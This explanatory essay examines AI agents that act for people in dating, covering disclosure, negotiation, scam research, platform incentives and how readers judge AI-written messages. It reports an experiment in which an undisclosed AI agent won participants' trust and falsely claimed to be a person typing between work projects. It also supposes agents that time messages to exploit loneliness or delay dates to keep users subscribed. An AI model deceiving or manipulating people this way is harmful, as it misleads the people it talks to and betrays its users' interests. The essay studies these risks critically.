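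A lie would probably get Ana her dinner, but Ben would be deciding on false information. He might turn down someone else because of it, or take a risk with his sexual health that he would otherwise have asked about. If he found out about Tom, he would blame Ana, who might not even know that his agent had asked. Lies also make honest people's answers less credible. If agents lied for everyone who was seeing someone else, every agent would say "no", and Ben's estimate would stay at 30% after hearing it. Someone who was seeing nobody else could not convince him of that through an agent.

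If Ana tells her agent to lie to Ben, it can refuse and offer to decline to answer his question instead. It shouldn't tell Ben what she asked for. OpenAI's 2025 rules bar its models from taking on the job of enforcing morality, and few people would confide in an agent that might report them to their dates. Ana could still lie to Ben herself, as she could have without an agent.

An agent's silence can become deceptive when something it said earlier stops being true. Suppose the agent truthfully told Ben in March that Ana was seeing nobody else, and she started seeing Tom in April. Ben may still be relying on the March answer. The agent should at least point this out to Ana and stop repeating that answer. If she and Ben have since agreed to be exclusive, he has a much stronger claim to know about Tom, and an agent that keeps deflecting his questions is helping her break a promise.

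### Withholding to stay safe

An agent should leave some questions unanswered until the two people have met. Suppose Ana has left a violent ex-husband who doesn't know where she lives now. Ben's agent asks for her address so that it can choose a restaurant halfway. Ben may be who he appears to be, but her ex-husband could also have set up the profile. Ana's agent cannot reliably tell which is true, so it should withhold her address without trying to judge. It can instead name a part of town that is convenient for her.

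If Ben is honest, he loses very little from this, since he can have dinner with Ana without knowing her address. If the agent guesses wrong about him, the harm to her could be enormous. The refusal should also sound routine. "She doesn't share her address before a first meeting" is fine if that is the agent's standard practice, but "she can't share it for safety reasons" reveals to a stranger that she is afraid of someone. The approved phrases that Wang and Jiang tested gave away hints like this too.

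Most people think a lie is sometimes justified, though Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. If Ana's ex-husband asked her sister whether Ana was at home, few would blame the sister for saying that Ana had moved to Portugal. The case for letting an agent lie is weaker, because it would have to judge from a few messages who was dangerous, and when it was wrong it would lie to people like Ben. If the agent never tells anyone where Ana is, she gets most of the protection without the agent having to make that judgement. A determined ex-husband who already has a guess to test can still learn something from a refusal, so Ana should be able to take over the conversation when that happens.

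Ben has safety interests as well. If Ana's ex-husband has threatened men she went out with, Ben could be in danger without knowing it, and she has good reason to tell him before he walks her home. A user with a history of violence might also want an agent to keep that history private "for safety". The agent would be badly wrong to treat this history like an address, which it can withhold to protect the user, because withholding a record of violence exposes the counterpart to possible danger.

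### When one agent bargains better

Project Deal tested what happens when one agent is more capable than the other. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each interview took less than ten minutes. The employees' agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them.

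Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards. That market produced 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

The stronger model got better terms. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets and estimated that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets. The price gaps could be somewhat overstated if Opus was also better at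 finding good opportunities, but Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation in 2025.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling a weaker agent to be tough did not make up for the difference either, as aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or, after accounting for asking prices, on what they sold for.

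The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Still, unnoticed losses seem likely to carry over to relationships, where they would be even harder to see. Anthropic could detect the gap because it watched the same bike sell in several markets. Ana sees only her own negotiation, and a trip across town has no market price to compare it with. If Ben's agent negotiates better than hers, she may find after two months that she has always travelled to his side of the city at times that suited him, though each arrangement looked reasonable. Ben may not have wanted this or noticed it.

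The rewards of winning a sale carry over much less well to relationships. The person who sold the bike for $65 keeps the money whether or not the buyer likes the bike. Ana gains little by winning an argument over the restaurant if Ben then dislikes his dinner. He can also reopen any agreement by sending her a message, or end it by not replying. And an agent told to get the best terms has to guess what those terms are worth to her. In Project Deal, one agent matched its owner's taste but bought him the same snowboard he already had, without finding out whether he needed another.

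Ana and Ben could leave their agents less to bargain over. Ana's agent could offer three options, each with an evening and a place that suit her, and Ben could pick one. The agent might choose three places near her flat, but Ben would see that and could ask for a fourth option. Even this is too much delegation for exclusivity or the terms of a reconciliation, because the value of those agreements comes from the two people making them, and a better negotiator can't add to it.

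### How much trust an undisclosed AI can win

An agent that bargains better for Ana might leave Ben with a longer bus ride, but one that is very good at winning his trust could affect whether he wants a relationship with her at all. Some of the best evidence on this comes from research on *romance-baiting* scams, in which criminals spend weeks or months building intimacy by text before steering their victims into fake investments. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 reported that their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers routinely pasted in a victim's messages and got a reply to send, as Ana does with a drafting assistant.

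The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They told participants that the study was about how relationships form online, and asked them to chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was in fact an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It split its messages into bursts, added typos, waited before replying, kept daily summaries of the conversation and got back in touch after long silences. The human partners had six hours of training. Both they and the agent followed the same general plan, adapted from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

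The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human overall, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed was not statistically significant. Participants sent the AI 70–80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

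The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. With 22 people, it comes to about ten installations against four, and the AI recommended a productivity tool while the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The human partners were also university staff chatting as part of their jobs, who may have been less attentive than someone who liked the participant, or than an experienced scammer. And participants had agreed to keep talking every day, whereas Ben can stop whenever he likes. So the experiment shows that an AI posing as a person can win a good deal of trust in a week, but not that it would win more of Ben's trust than Ana could by herself.

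Some participants had doubts, but the agent explained them away. One asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, though the researchers attributed this largely to hindsight. The participant who had asked about AI said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Ben's position would differ in that Ana is real. But if he had come to trust her because she always seemed to remember his bad days and ask about them, he would be trusting her for something her agent had done.

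Software is unlikely to warn him. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and every alert was a false alarm. OpenAI's tool flagged a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The conversations covered only first contact and trust-building, which look friendly, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little chance of distinguishing them from ordinary courtship. The request for money comes later in the scam, and the researchers expect human criminals to keep handling it.

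Ana's agent could therefore avoid every false statement and still manipulate Ben. It might notice that he replies fastest when he is lonely and start writing to him late on Sunday evenings, or bring up whichever of Ana's interests match his. One test for manipulation is whether the tactic would still work if Ben knew what the agent was doing and why. Telling him that Ana likes ramen would pass this test, but the Sunday messages probably wouldn't.

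How Ana's agent treats Ben depends a lot on the goal she gives it, as well as on any aims its provider has built in. If she tells it to get Ben to dinner, his hesitation becomes an obstacle, and an agent that is good at persuasion will look for ways around it. She could instead ask it to find out whether he would like to come, in which case it would have done its job even if he said no.

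## When the provider profits from continued use

If a dating company supplies Ana's agent, it could lose two customers when her dinner with Ben goes well, because they might both cancel their subscriptions and never come back. The company would have delivered what it advertises, but it might earn less than if the evening had been slightly disappointing.

### What a subscriber is worth

Suppose Ana pays *p* dollars at the start of each month, and in any month there is a probability *q* that she finds a partner and leaves. She pays for the first month, for the second with probability 1 − *q*, for the third with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. On average she pays for 1/*q* months, so the company can expect *p*/*q* dollars from her. At $30 a month, doubling her monthly chance of finding a partner from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the company's expected revenue from her, from $300 to $150.

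A company can lose money by matching people badly, because people also leave when they give up. Suppose a subscription costs $30 a month, and each month 5% of subscribers leave with a partner and 15% leave in frustration. Subscribers then stay for five months on average and pay $150. If better matching raises the share who leave with a partner to 8% and cuts the share who leave in frustration to 7%, the average payment rises to $200. Dating companies that are losing subscribers may be in this position, though a total of paying users doesn't show how many people left for each reason.

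Reputation helps too, since happy couples tell their friends. But at $30 a month, a company that doubled *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 would need twice as many new subscribers to earn what it did before.

A company with a better service could also charge more. In the model in *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022), people keep paying as long as the price is no more than their chance of finding a partner in that period times what a partner is worth to them. If a partner were worth $300 to Ana, she would pay up to $30 a month when *q*, her monthly chance of finding one, is 0.1, and up to $60 when it is 0.2. The company would earn $300 on average either way, but sooner with the better service. A subscription therefore creates a conflict of interest only if something stops the price from rising with quality. The most likely obstacle is that Ana can't tell what *q* is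 before she pays.

### Charging for dates or for success

The new matchmakers Amata and Known charge for dates instead of months, and Axios reports that Known's fee also helps prevent no-shows. To see how this changes the incentive, suppose Ana goes on one date a month and one date in ten leads to a relationship. The service could improve by arranging twice as many dates or by making each date twice as likely to work. These are the company's expected earnings from her in each case:

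| What Ana pays | At first | Twice as many dates | Dates twice as likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 a month | $300 | $158 | $150 |
| $20 per date | $200 | $200, in about half the time | $100 |
| $300 on success | $300 | $300, in about half the time | $300, in half the time |
| $300 at the start | $300 | $300 | $300 |

(The $158 reflects a 19% chance that at least one of two dates works.)

A company that charges Ana per date gains from getting her out to dinner soon, which suits her better than paying to swipe. But if the dinner goes well enough that she stops looking, the company still loses the fees for later dates.

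A success fee looks best in the table, but it is hard to collect, because Ana and Ben could tell the company that things hadn't worked out. The fee also depends on a definition of success. If it fell due after three months together, the company would profit if its agent talked Ana out of leaving Ben in the eleventh week. Charging at the start avoids both problems, but once the company has been paid, it has little reason beyond its reputation to do the work well.

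Cui and Hamilton compare a subscription with a single price that covers the whole search. They prove that the subscription always earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the profit from the single price. When serving another user costs almost nothing, as it does online, the single price earns more. It also gets a larger share of users matched if matching is slow enough. The gap in incentives widens when the company can use what it knows about people to choose their matches, because a company that charges a subscription then earns most by offering the worst matches available, while one that charges a single price earns most by matching people quickly.

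If this is right, dating apps are serving people badly and giving up profit, so something must keep them from switching. It could be distrust, because few people would pay an app several hundred dollars for a promise to try hard. Some expensive matchmakers do work this way. Selective Search sells a fixed number of introductions over a set period, and its website contrasts this with apps that profit from ongoing fees.

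### Fast introductions and good ones

The *p*/*q* formula treats departure as final, but many people who leave a dating app with a partner return within a year or two. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a monopoly platform whose customers can return. Each person's tastes are a point on a circle, and two people fit better the closer their points are. The platform can tell whether two people's points are within a certain distance of each other, and it introduces only those whose points are. A couple then leaves the platform and gradually learns how well they fit. They either stay together or split up and pay a fee to search again.

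The first search is free in this model, so the platform earns money only from failed relationships. If a share γ of couples last, people have 1/γ − 1 failed relationships on average and pay the fee after each one. On average, they pay it twice if a third of couples last and once if half do.

Faster introductions increase the platform's profit. If Ana can replace Ben quickly, she has less reason to settle for him, so she comes back more often. Better information about fit reduces profit because more couples stay together. Users benefit from both improvements, so their interests match the platform's on speed but not on fit. Antler and colleagues find that this also holds when platforms charge monthly fees or earn a little from advertising.

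AI could speed up introductions by helping with drafting and scheduling, and a clone that closely resembled Ana would provide better information about fit. On this model, a monopoly would invest in faster introductions and neglect the information about fit. This is a prediction about incentives, and the paper offers no evidence that any company has reasoned this way.

Competition should weaken the conflict. *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) analyses when matchmakers would offer less effective matching to keep clients paying. *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by two of the researchers, explains the results. A monopoly can charge a lot, so losing a customer is expensive, whereas rivals have thin margins and must keep improving to win customers. But a dating service is more useful when more people use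 it. A company that matches people efficiently shrinks its own pool of users, which pushes it back towards worse matching.

The researchers say they aren't accusing matchmaking firms of deliberately supplying poor technology. They do report a suggestive case from recruiting, where a senior executive complained that good matching was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them. The firm then experimented with less effective technology. This is an anecdote about an unnamed company in another industry, but it shows that managers can notice the problem and act on it.

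How much competition dating companies face is debatable. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group critical of the industry, says that Match Group and Bumble control the vast majority of the market. Ana can now get advice and drafts from a general chatbot, or pay a start-up to find her a date, but neither gives her access to the people on Tinder.

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) shows how a monopoly could use detailed data to prolong a search. In this model, everyone agrees on who is desirable. Suppose a match gives each person 4 points if both are highly sought-after, 2 if only one is, and 1 if neither is. The user loses half a point with each recommendation, through fees or time spent watching advertisements, and one newcomer in four is sought-after.

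If the platform paired equally sought-after people, everyone would accept the first recommendation and pay half a point. It earns more by showing the most sought-after users an equal only one time in four. They then need four recommendations on average, which cost 2 points and leave them with 2 of the 4 points the match is worth. Settling for someone less sought-after would also give them 2 points, so they are only just willing to keep looking. The platform collects four times as much from them. Their other recommendations are people the platform knows they will reject, and those people's time is wasted too.

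The incentive disappears if the platform can charge enough. With fees of at least 2 points for sought-after users and 1 point for the rest, it would do best to match everyone properly at once. An earlier version, Gieselmann's *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2024), mentions Apple's $999.99 limit on in-app purchases as one possible constraint on fees, since traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that. Overconfidence also helps sustain monthly fees, because someone who expects to find a partner within two months will sign up at a price that turns out to be expensive over ten.

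These models assume that companies know a good deal about who belongs with whom. Cui and Hamilton imagine a platform that could identify a user's perfect match and would have a financial reason never to reveal it. But Joel and colleagues could predict almost nothing about how much one person would especially desire another before they met, which suggests that a company couldn't identify a perfect match to hide. A company can identify people whom nearly everyone likes and people who reply, so it is much more capable of rationing access to them. Gieselmann's model is therefore more realistic in this respect than Cui and Hamilton's.

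It also isn't proof of bad faith if an app shows Ana only a few people. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) shows that a platform can limit choice, charge more than an unrestricted rival and still attract customers. When everyone sees more people, Ana has more choice but also faces more competition for Ben. People with poorer prospects elsewhere may gladly pay for a service that shows everyone fewer people.

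### How the conflict could reach Ana's agent

A dating app's feed can rank one profile above another, but an agent can also tell its user Ana why she should prefer that profile. Suppose it has found Ben, who lives nearby and wants the same things as Ana, and a very popular man who rarely answers messages. It could show her the popular man first and say he is worth a try. When Ben suggests dinner, it could advise another week of messages so that she feels comfortable. The replies it drafts could ask Ben another question about his holiday instead of proposing a time and place to meet. After a lukewarm first date, it could mention how many people have joined since Monday, or offer her a paid boost.

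Any of this could also be honest advice. Some people should take another week before meeting a stranger, and some first dates are lukewarm for good reason. Ana sees one suggestion at a time and cannot compare it with what a disinterested agent would have suggested.

A company can bias an agent's advice without intending to. If engineers try several versions of an agent and keep the one whose users renew most often, they may select for advice that delays meetings, even if they never read the advice. They may also select for good advice, since people renew services they like, and they can't tell which they have done from renewal figures alone.

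Selling to Ana through her agent would extend what the apps already do. Hinge users could pay $3.99 to send a "rose" to a "standout" profile, according to Michigan Public (2024). Grindr's Edge costs $120 a month, while most app add-ons cost between $15 and $50. Marketplace reports that chief executive George Arison described Edge as a deliberate attempt to win more premium members. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription. According to the company filing that Marketplace cites, 82.1% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from the app itself rather than from sources such as advertising.

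Because so few people pay, an agent may also favour those who do. If Ana pays $120 a month and Ben pays nothing, the company has a reason to recommend Ben to Ana whether or not she would suit him, because she is paying to meet people.

The *p*/*q* formula fits Grindr poorly. Arison calls it a social network for gay people, and the company is expanding into health care and travel. If members keep using the app after they meet someone they like, good matches needn't reduce its revenue much.

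The maker of a general chatbot has no reason to keep Ana single, because she won't cancel ChatGPT when she falls for Ben and may well use it more. The company has a commercial interest in her continuing to bring it every ambiguous text and quarrel, so for this provider *q* is the chance that she stops needing help. It might therefore earn less from an assistant that taught her to apologise to her sister unaided, even though that assistant would be better for her.

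### What cases and complaints have established

The best-known lawsuit about engagement design has not produced a ruling on that design. On Valentine's Day 2024, six dating app users sued Match Group in California. They claimed that game-like features on Tinder, Hinge and other apps lock people into a "perpetual pay-to-play loop", the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2024). Match Group told Michigan Public that the suit had "zero merit", that its business model was not based on advertising or engagement metrics, and that it tried to get people on dates and off its apps.

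In December 2024 a magistrate judge said the case should go to arbitration (Whitford, 2024, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*). The court put the case on hold in the meantime (Top Class Actions, 2024, *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc*), so it did not decide whether the apps are addictive by design. Other suits are likely to go to arbitration too, because almost all major dating apps have arbitration clauses in their terms (Morrison and Smithurst, 2025, *Swiping Right to Arbitration*). Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn what the evidence showed.

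Match Group's reply doesn't refute the economic argument, since a company can earn more from someone who subscribes for longer without measuring engagement. But the lawsuit's argument is also incomplete, because game-like features could make people swipe too much even if the company never held back a good match.

Regulators have made more progress on how companies sell subscriptions. In August 2025 Match Group agreed to pay $14 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case (Fortune, 2025). Match.com had offered six free months to subscribers who didn't "meet someone special", and the commission alleged that it failed to disclose the many conditions. The company agreed to state them clearly, make cancellation easier and not retaliate against customers who dispute charges. It admitted no liability and said the allegations either concerned practices that had ended years earlier or were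 mischaracterisations. The commission had not opened a refund process by late November 2026, according to *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)* (Levine, 2026).

A guarantee of free service when the company fails a subscriber could reduce the provider's conflict of interest, because failure would cost the company money. If few subscribers can meet the guarantee's conditions, the company avoids that cost and the incentive doesn't work.

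*Tinder $60.5M Age Discrimination Class Action Settlement* (Levine, 2026) reports that Tinder's $60.5 million settlement in California covers about 268,000 people who bought Tinder Plus or Gold when they were roughly 30 or older. That is about $226 each before costs. The case concerns price rather than matching, but it bears on Gieselmann's solution. Charging people different fees can remove the reason to mismatch them, but customers may object to the difference, and sometimes the law gives them grounds to.

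Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes a newer complaint, a proposed class action in New York in which a user alleges that Match.com advertises "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they require another payment. If the allegation is true, the company is selling access to those matches, which is different from hiding them to prolong a subscription.

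Many users suspect more. Alizadeh and colleagues analysed 7,043 reviews of Tinder and interviewed 30 of its users, and describe the harms people attributed to its algorithm, their theories of how it worked and how they tried to get round it. This is good evidence of distrust, but users can't see how Tinder ranks profiles, and people who write reviews are often unhappy. One reader, commenting on the Top Class Actions report, says that eight likes arrived on the day a subscription ran out. An app could time its notifications that way to win back subscribers, but the likes could also have come by chance, and someone who had just cancelled would be especially likely to notice them.

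Other conduct is just as ambiguous. Fullerton (2026) points out in *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* that Hinge's new lesson for people who send borderline messages retains paying subscribers whom a ban would remove. But a lesson might also be the fairer response to a minor offence.

Dating apps do lead to relationships. In a survey of 500 users by the marketing firm SimpleTexting, cited by INSEAD Knowledge, 36% said they had found one that lasted at least six months. This makes it unlikely that companies keep everyone single, but the survey can't measure how many more people would have found partners on an app with other incentives. None of these cases proves that a dating company has withheld a good match to keep someone paying, or that an AI agent has delayed a date for that reason.

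### Loyalty, audits and agents that Ana owns

In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some companies that hold people's personal data should count as *information fiduciaries*, with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog made a related proposal to forbid companies from using people's data, or designing products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under such a rule, Ana's agent could tell her to wait a week because she was nervous, but not because her subscription was about to renew.

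Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors owe duties to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on the very conduct that harms users. A statute could put the duty to users first, since directors must obey the law even when that reduces profits. Disloyalty would still be hard to prove, because the same sentence can be loyal or disloyal depending on why the agent produced it.

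A matchmaker also has to be loyal to two people. If Ana wants to meet on Friday and Ben wants to meet on Saturday, it can't get both of them what they want. Lawyers generally avoid representing both sides of a negotiation for this reason. A narrower duty would be workable. The company could promise never to put its own revenue ahead of either person's interest in meeting or not meeting, and let them choose the day themselves.

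Audits could supply some of the missing proof. An auditor with access to company records could check whether an app showed Ana the people its software rated most likely to suit her, and whether this changed as her renewal date approached. To test the commenter's suspicion, the auditor could compare the likes that subscribers received just before and just after their subscriptions lapsed, and check when other users had sent them. The auditor could also run an agent through thousands of simulated conversations, vary only the user's subscription status, and count the messages before the agent proposed a date. Because the other side of each conversation would be simulated, no real user would receive messages from a fake person.

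Audits need a company's cooperation or a legal right to its records. Outsiders may soon have even less information about Bumble, which agreed in October 2026 to sell itself to the investment firm Ithaca Holdings. Once private, Bumble may stop publishing figures such as its quarterly number of paying users. Fullerton puts the price at $1.3 billion, or $6.05 a share, compared with a valuation of around $14 billion when Bumble went public in 2021. Ithaca calls the purchase "a bet on the future of humanity" and says technology should serve human connection, and Bumble says it will continue to pursue the same purpose. Neither statement specifies what Bumble's AI will be optimised for.

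Ana could avoid much of the conflict by using an agent that she chooses, pays for and can replace. It would have no stake in whether she renewed her dating subscription, so it could tell her to cancel. It could use several dating apps and keep a record of how each treated her. Many users could pool these records to look for patterns that none of them could see alone.

Owning the agent has limits, though. It could choose only among the people each app showed it, and an app could block it. Even if she controlled the rest of the software, the agent would probably run on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which has its own interest in her continued use. She would also take on the security problems of giving an agent her passwords, which a dating company's built-in assistant mostly avoids.

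Even if an agent were wholly loyal to Ana, that loyalty would give it no duty to Ben. A dating company has some reason to protect Ben because he is also its customer and may leave if its agent pesters him. Ana's own agent has no such reason. It could serve her faithfully while writing to him on Sunday evenings when he is lonely, or bargaining him into crossing the city every week.

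## How recipients react to AI-written messages

If Ana's agent has no obligation to Ben, he has to judge the messages he receives for himself. People are poor at recognising AI writing, but they think less of anyone they suspect of using it. They usually also think less of someone who admits using it, although the best-known dating experiment found no such effect.

### Recognising AI writing

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports the largest early test of whether people can recognize AI-written profiles. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions from dating, job and home-rental profiles and guessed which ones AI had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50–52% of the time, about the same as chance. Paying people for correct answers about dating profiles did not help (51.6%), and neither did giving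 them immediate feedback on the job profiles (51.2%).

Readers agreed with each other slightly more than expected by chance because they shared mistaken ideas. They took long words and unusual phrases as signs of AI, but humans had written most of the profiles that contained them. They thought mentions of family pointed to a human, but family came up about equally in both kinds of profile. Repetition was a much better clue, since repetitive profiles were 47% more likely to come from AI, but readers gave it little weight. A rule that flagged profiles other people had found repetitive or nonsensical would have been right 58.8% of the time.

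Jakesch and colleagues then used these mistaken ideas to select AI-written profiles that people would take for human-written. Readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans wrote. Ana could do something similar by accident if she asks for five drafts and always sends the one that sounds most natural.

Those models predate ChatGPT, so the exact figures are outdated, and repetition may no longer be a sign of AI writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) review more recent detection studies and conclude that people are increasingly unable to tell AI text from human writing, even if they know a lot about language models. Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment showed that conversation doesn't necessarily help either.

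Ben's hunches are therefore of little use. Suppose AI wrote 30% of the opening messages he receives, and he correctly classifies 52% of both AI-written and human-written messages. When he decides that a message came from AI, he has about a 32% chance of being right (0.156 ÷ 0.492), barely above the 30% chance that any given message came from AI.

Ana's sister may do better than the participants in these experiments, because they read texts by strangers and she knows how Ana normally writes. She might notice that Ana has suddenly started using semicolons. Ana could also reveal that she used a chatbot by pasting in its "Here's a warmer version" along with the message.

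### What suspicion costs

Even an unfounded suspicion that AI wrote a message can affect how the recipient treats the sender. In the smart-reply experiments by Hohenstein and colleagues, people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using suggested replies. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) calls the loss of trust caused by such suspicion the *replicant effect* and cites earlier evidence of it in chats, online dating and email.

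In 2019, Jakesch led an experiment on how labelling Airbnb hosts' profiles as AI-written affects trust in the hosts. According to the summary in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), people who saw only AI-labelled profiles trusted the hosts about as much as people who saw only profiles they believed humans had written. Trust in the AI-labelled profiles fell significantly when people saw a mixture of the two.

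One explanation is that a label is informative only if it sets someone apart. If only some hosts use AI, a guest may wonder why this one didn't bother to write a few sentences, but if every host uses it, the guest learns nothing about a particular host from the label. The penalty might then shrink as AI use spreads. This wouldn't necessarily benefit Ben, because he would stop holding AI use against Ana partly because he no longer expected to learn much about anyone from their messages.

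*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* also reports three experiments in which a total of 940 people each reviewed four invented freelancers, who had a name, a photo and a press release. Humans had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI, for example by changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers". Reviewers wrongly thought that AI had definitely or probably written 35–42% of the press releases, depending on the group of freelancers. The researchers may have raised these figures by telling reviewers in the question that the freelancers might have used AI.

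Reviewers who felt sure that a human had written the sample rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 70–80 out of 100, while those who strongly suspected AI rated it at about 40. Suspicion probably didn't cause the whole gap. The researchers randomly varied the style of the writing but could not randomly assign suspicion, and a reviewer who found a press release dull might have both suspected AI and preferred to hire someone else. The result also may not fully apply to Ben and Ana, because a client is buying the writing itself, while Ben mostly wants to learn about Ana.

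### Who comes under false suspicion

Reviewers suspected AI use in 42.2% of the samples when the freelancer appeared to be a man and 35.3% when the freelancer appeared to be a woman. The difference arose in the samples edited to sound like AI. With ordinary writing, reviewers suspected men and women about equally. One possible reason is a stereotype that men are keener on new technology.

Freelancers with East Asian names and photos were suspected of using AI 42.0% of the time, compared with 35.1% for those who appeared to be white Americans. This difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for writing style. The experiment on race found no significant difference in suspicion between Black and white men. No experiment found that the same level of suspicion harmed one group more than another.

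If the result for East Asian names holds up, people who date in a second language could face particular trouble. Some have good reason to use AI to sound fluent, but those who learned careful, formal English at school could also be suspected of using it even when they haven't.

A false suspicion is also hard to correct, because someone who had used AI could deny it just as easily. In a study by Nakano and colleagues, some readers were told that AI had written none of a text when it had written all of it. Many said they trusted or admired the writer more as a result. Ben would do better to ask Ana for a voice note or a phone call, which would tell him something about her even if it didn't settle who wrote the message.

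### A match that readers believed was an AI

In a dating experiment, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025) found no penalty for answers attributed to an AI (*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*). They told German and Canadian participants that the study was testing a matchmaking algorithm. Participants answered ten questions from a set designed to create closeness between strangers, then read the answers of their supposed match. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the match was human and others that it was an AI partner, but everyone read the same answers, written by ChatGPT.

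The 307 people in the analysis rated their closeness to the match at 4.11 on a seven-point scale if they believed it was human and 3.85 if they believed it was an AI. Their interest in love, friendship or sex with the match averaged 3.17 if they believed it was human and 3.00 if they believed it was an AI, on a five-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant. How much people liked the answers predicted both ratings far better than their age, loneliness or attitude to AI did.

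However, the analysis adjusted for how much people liked the answers, which the label may also have affected. People rated the same answers 5.39 on average when they believed a human had written them and 5.09 when they believed an AI had. A simple test on these published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. If the label made people like the answers less, and they felt less close to the match as a result, the adjustment would have hidden that part of the effect.

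Without the adjustment, the difference in closeness is 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence of a penalty but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Szczuka and colleagues excluded 192 of their 543 recruits for misidentifying what their match was. This probably widened the differences between the groups. Someone who was told that the match was human but found the answers artificial was likely to be excluded from the human group, leaving people who found the answers more convincing. The exclusions therefore make the lack of a significant penalty more persuasive but the difference in liking less reliable.

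### A person who used AI

Most other experiments measure what people think of a human who had help from AI. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, 261 people in Japan read texts such as a thank-you letter, a news report and a passage from a novel, and rated the writer. They were then told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, shown those sentences highlighted, and asked to rate the writer again. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 and was made up, since AI had written all the texts.

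Ratings of the writer's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability generally fell, and they fell further the more AI involvement the researchers claimed. Three of the texts were personal messages to friends or letters of thanks, including one to a friend in hospital. On each seven-point question, these lowered trust by about a third of a point more than factual descriptions did and likability by half a point more, but they lowered perceived competence less. People who knew more about AI were more forgiving.

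Some readers also changed their minds about the writing. In 132 of 929 explanations, they mentioned qualities such as a mechanical or unnatural style, although the text had not changed since they first rated it. If Ana tells Ben about the chatbot a month later, he may reread the messages he enjoyed and find them colder.

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from work and education. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, trust fell when someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using it. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human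 had checked the result.

A newer experiment used a message closer to a breakup text. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who then learned that ChatGPT had drafted the letter gave the director an average trust rating of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among the others, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. They also found the director less committed and less authentic, and the director's way of working less typical. These judgements statistically accounted for the loss of trust, but the researchers measured trust and the judgements at about the same time, so it is hard to be sure which led to which.

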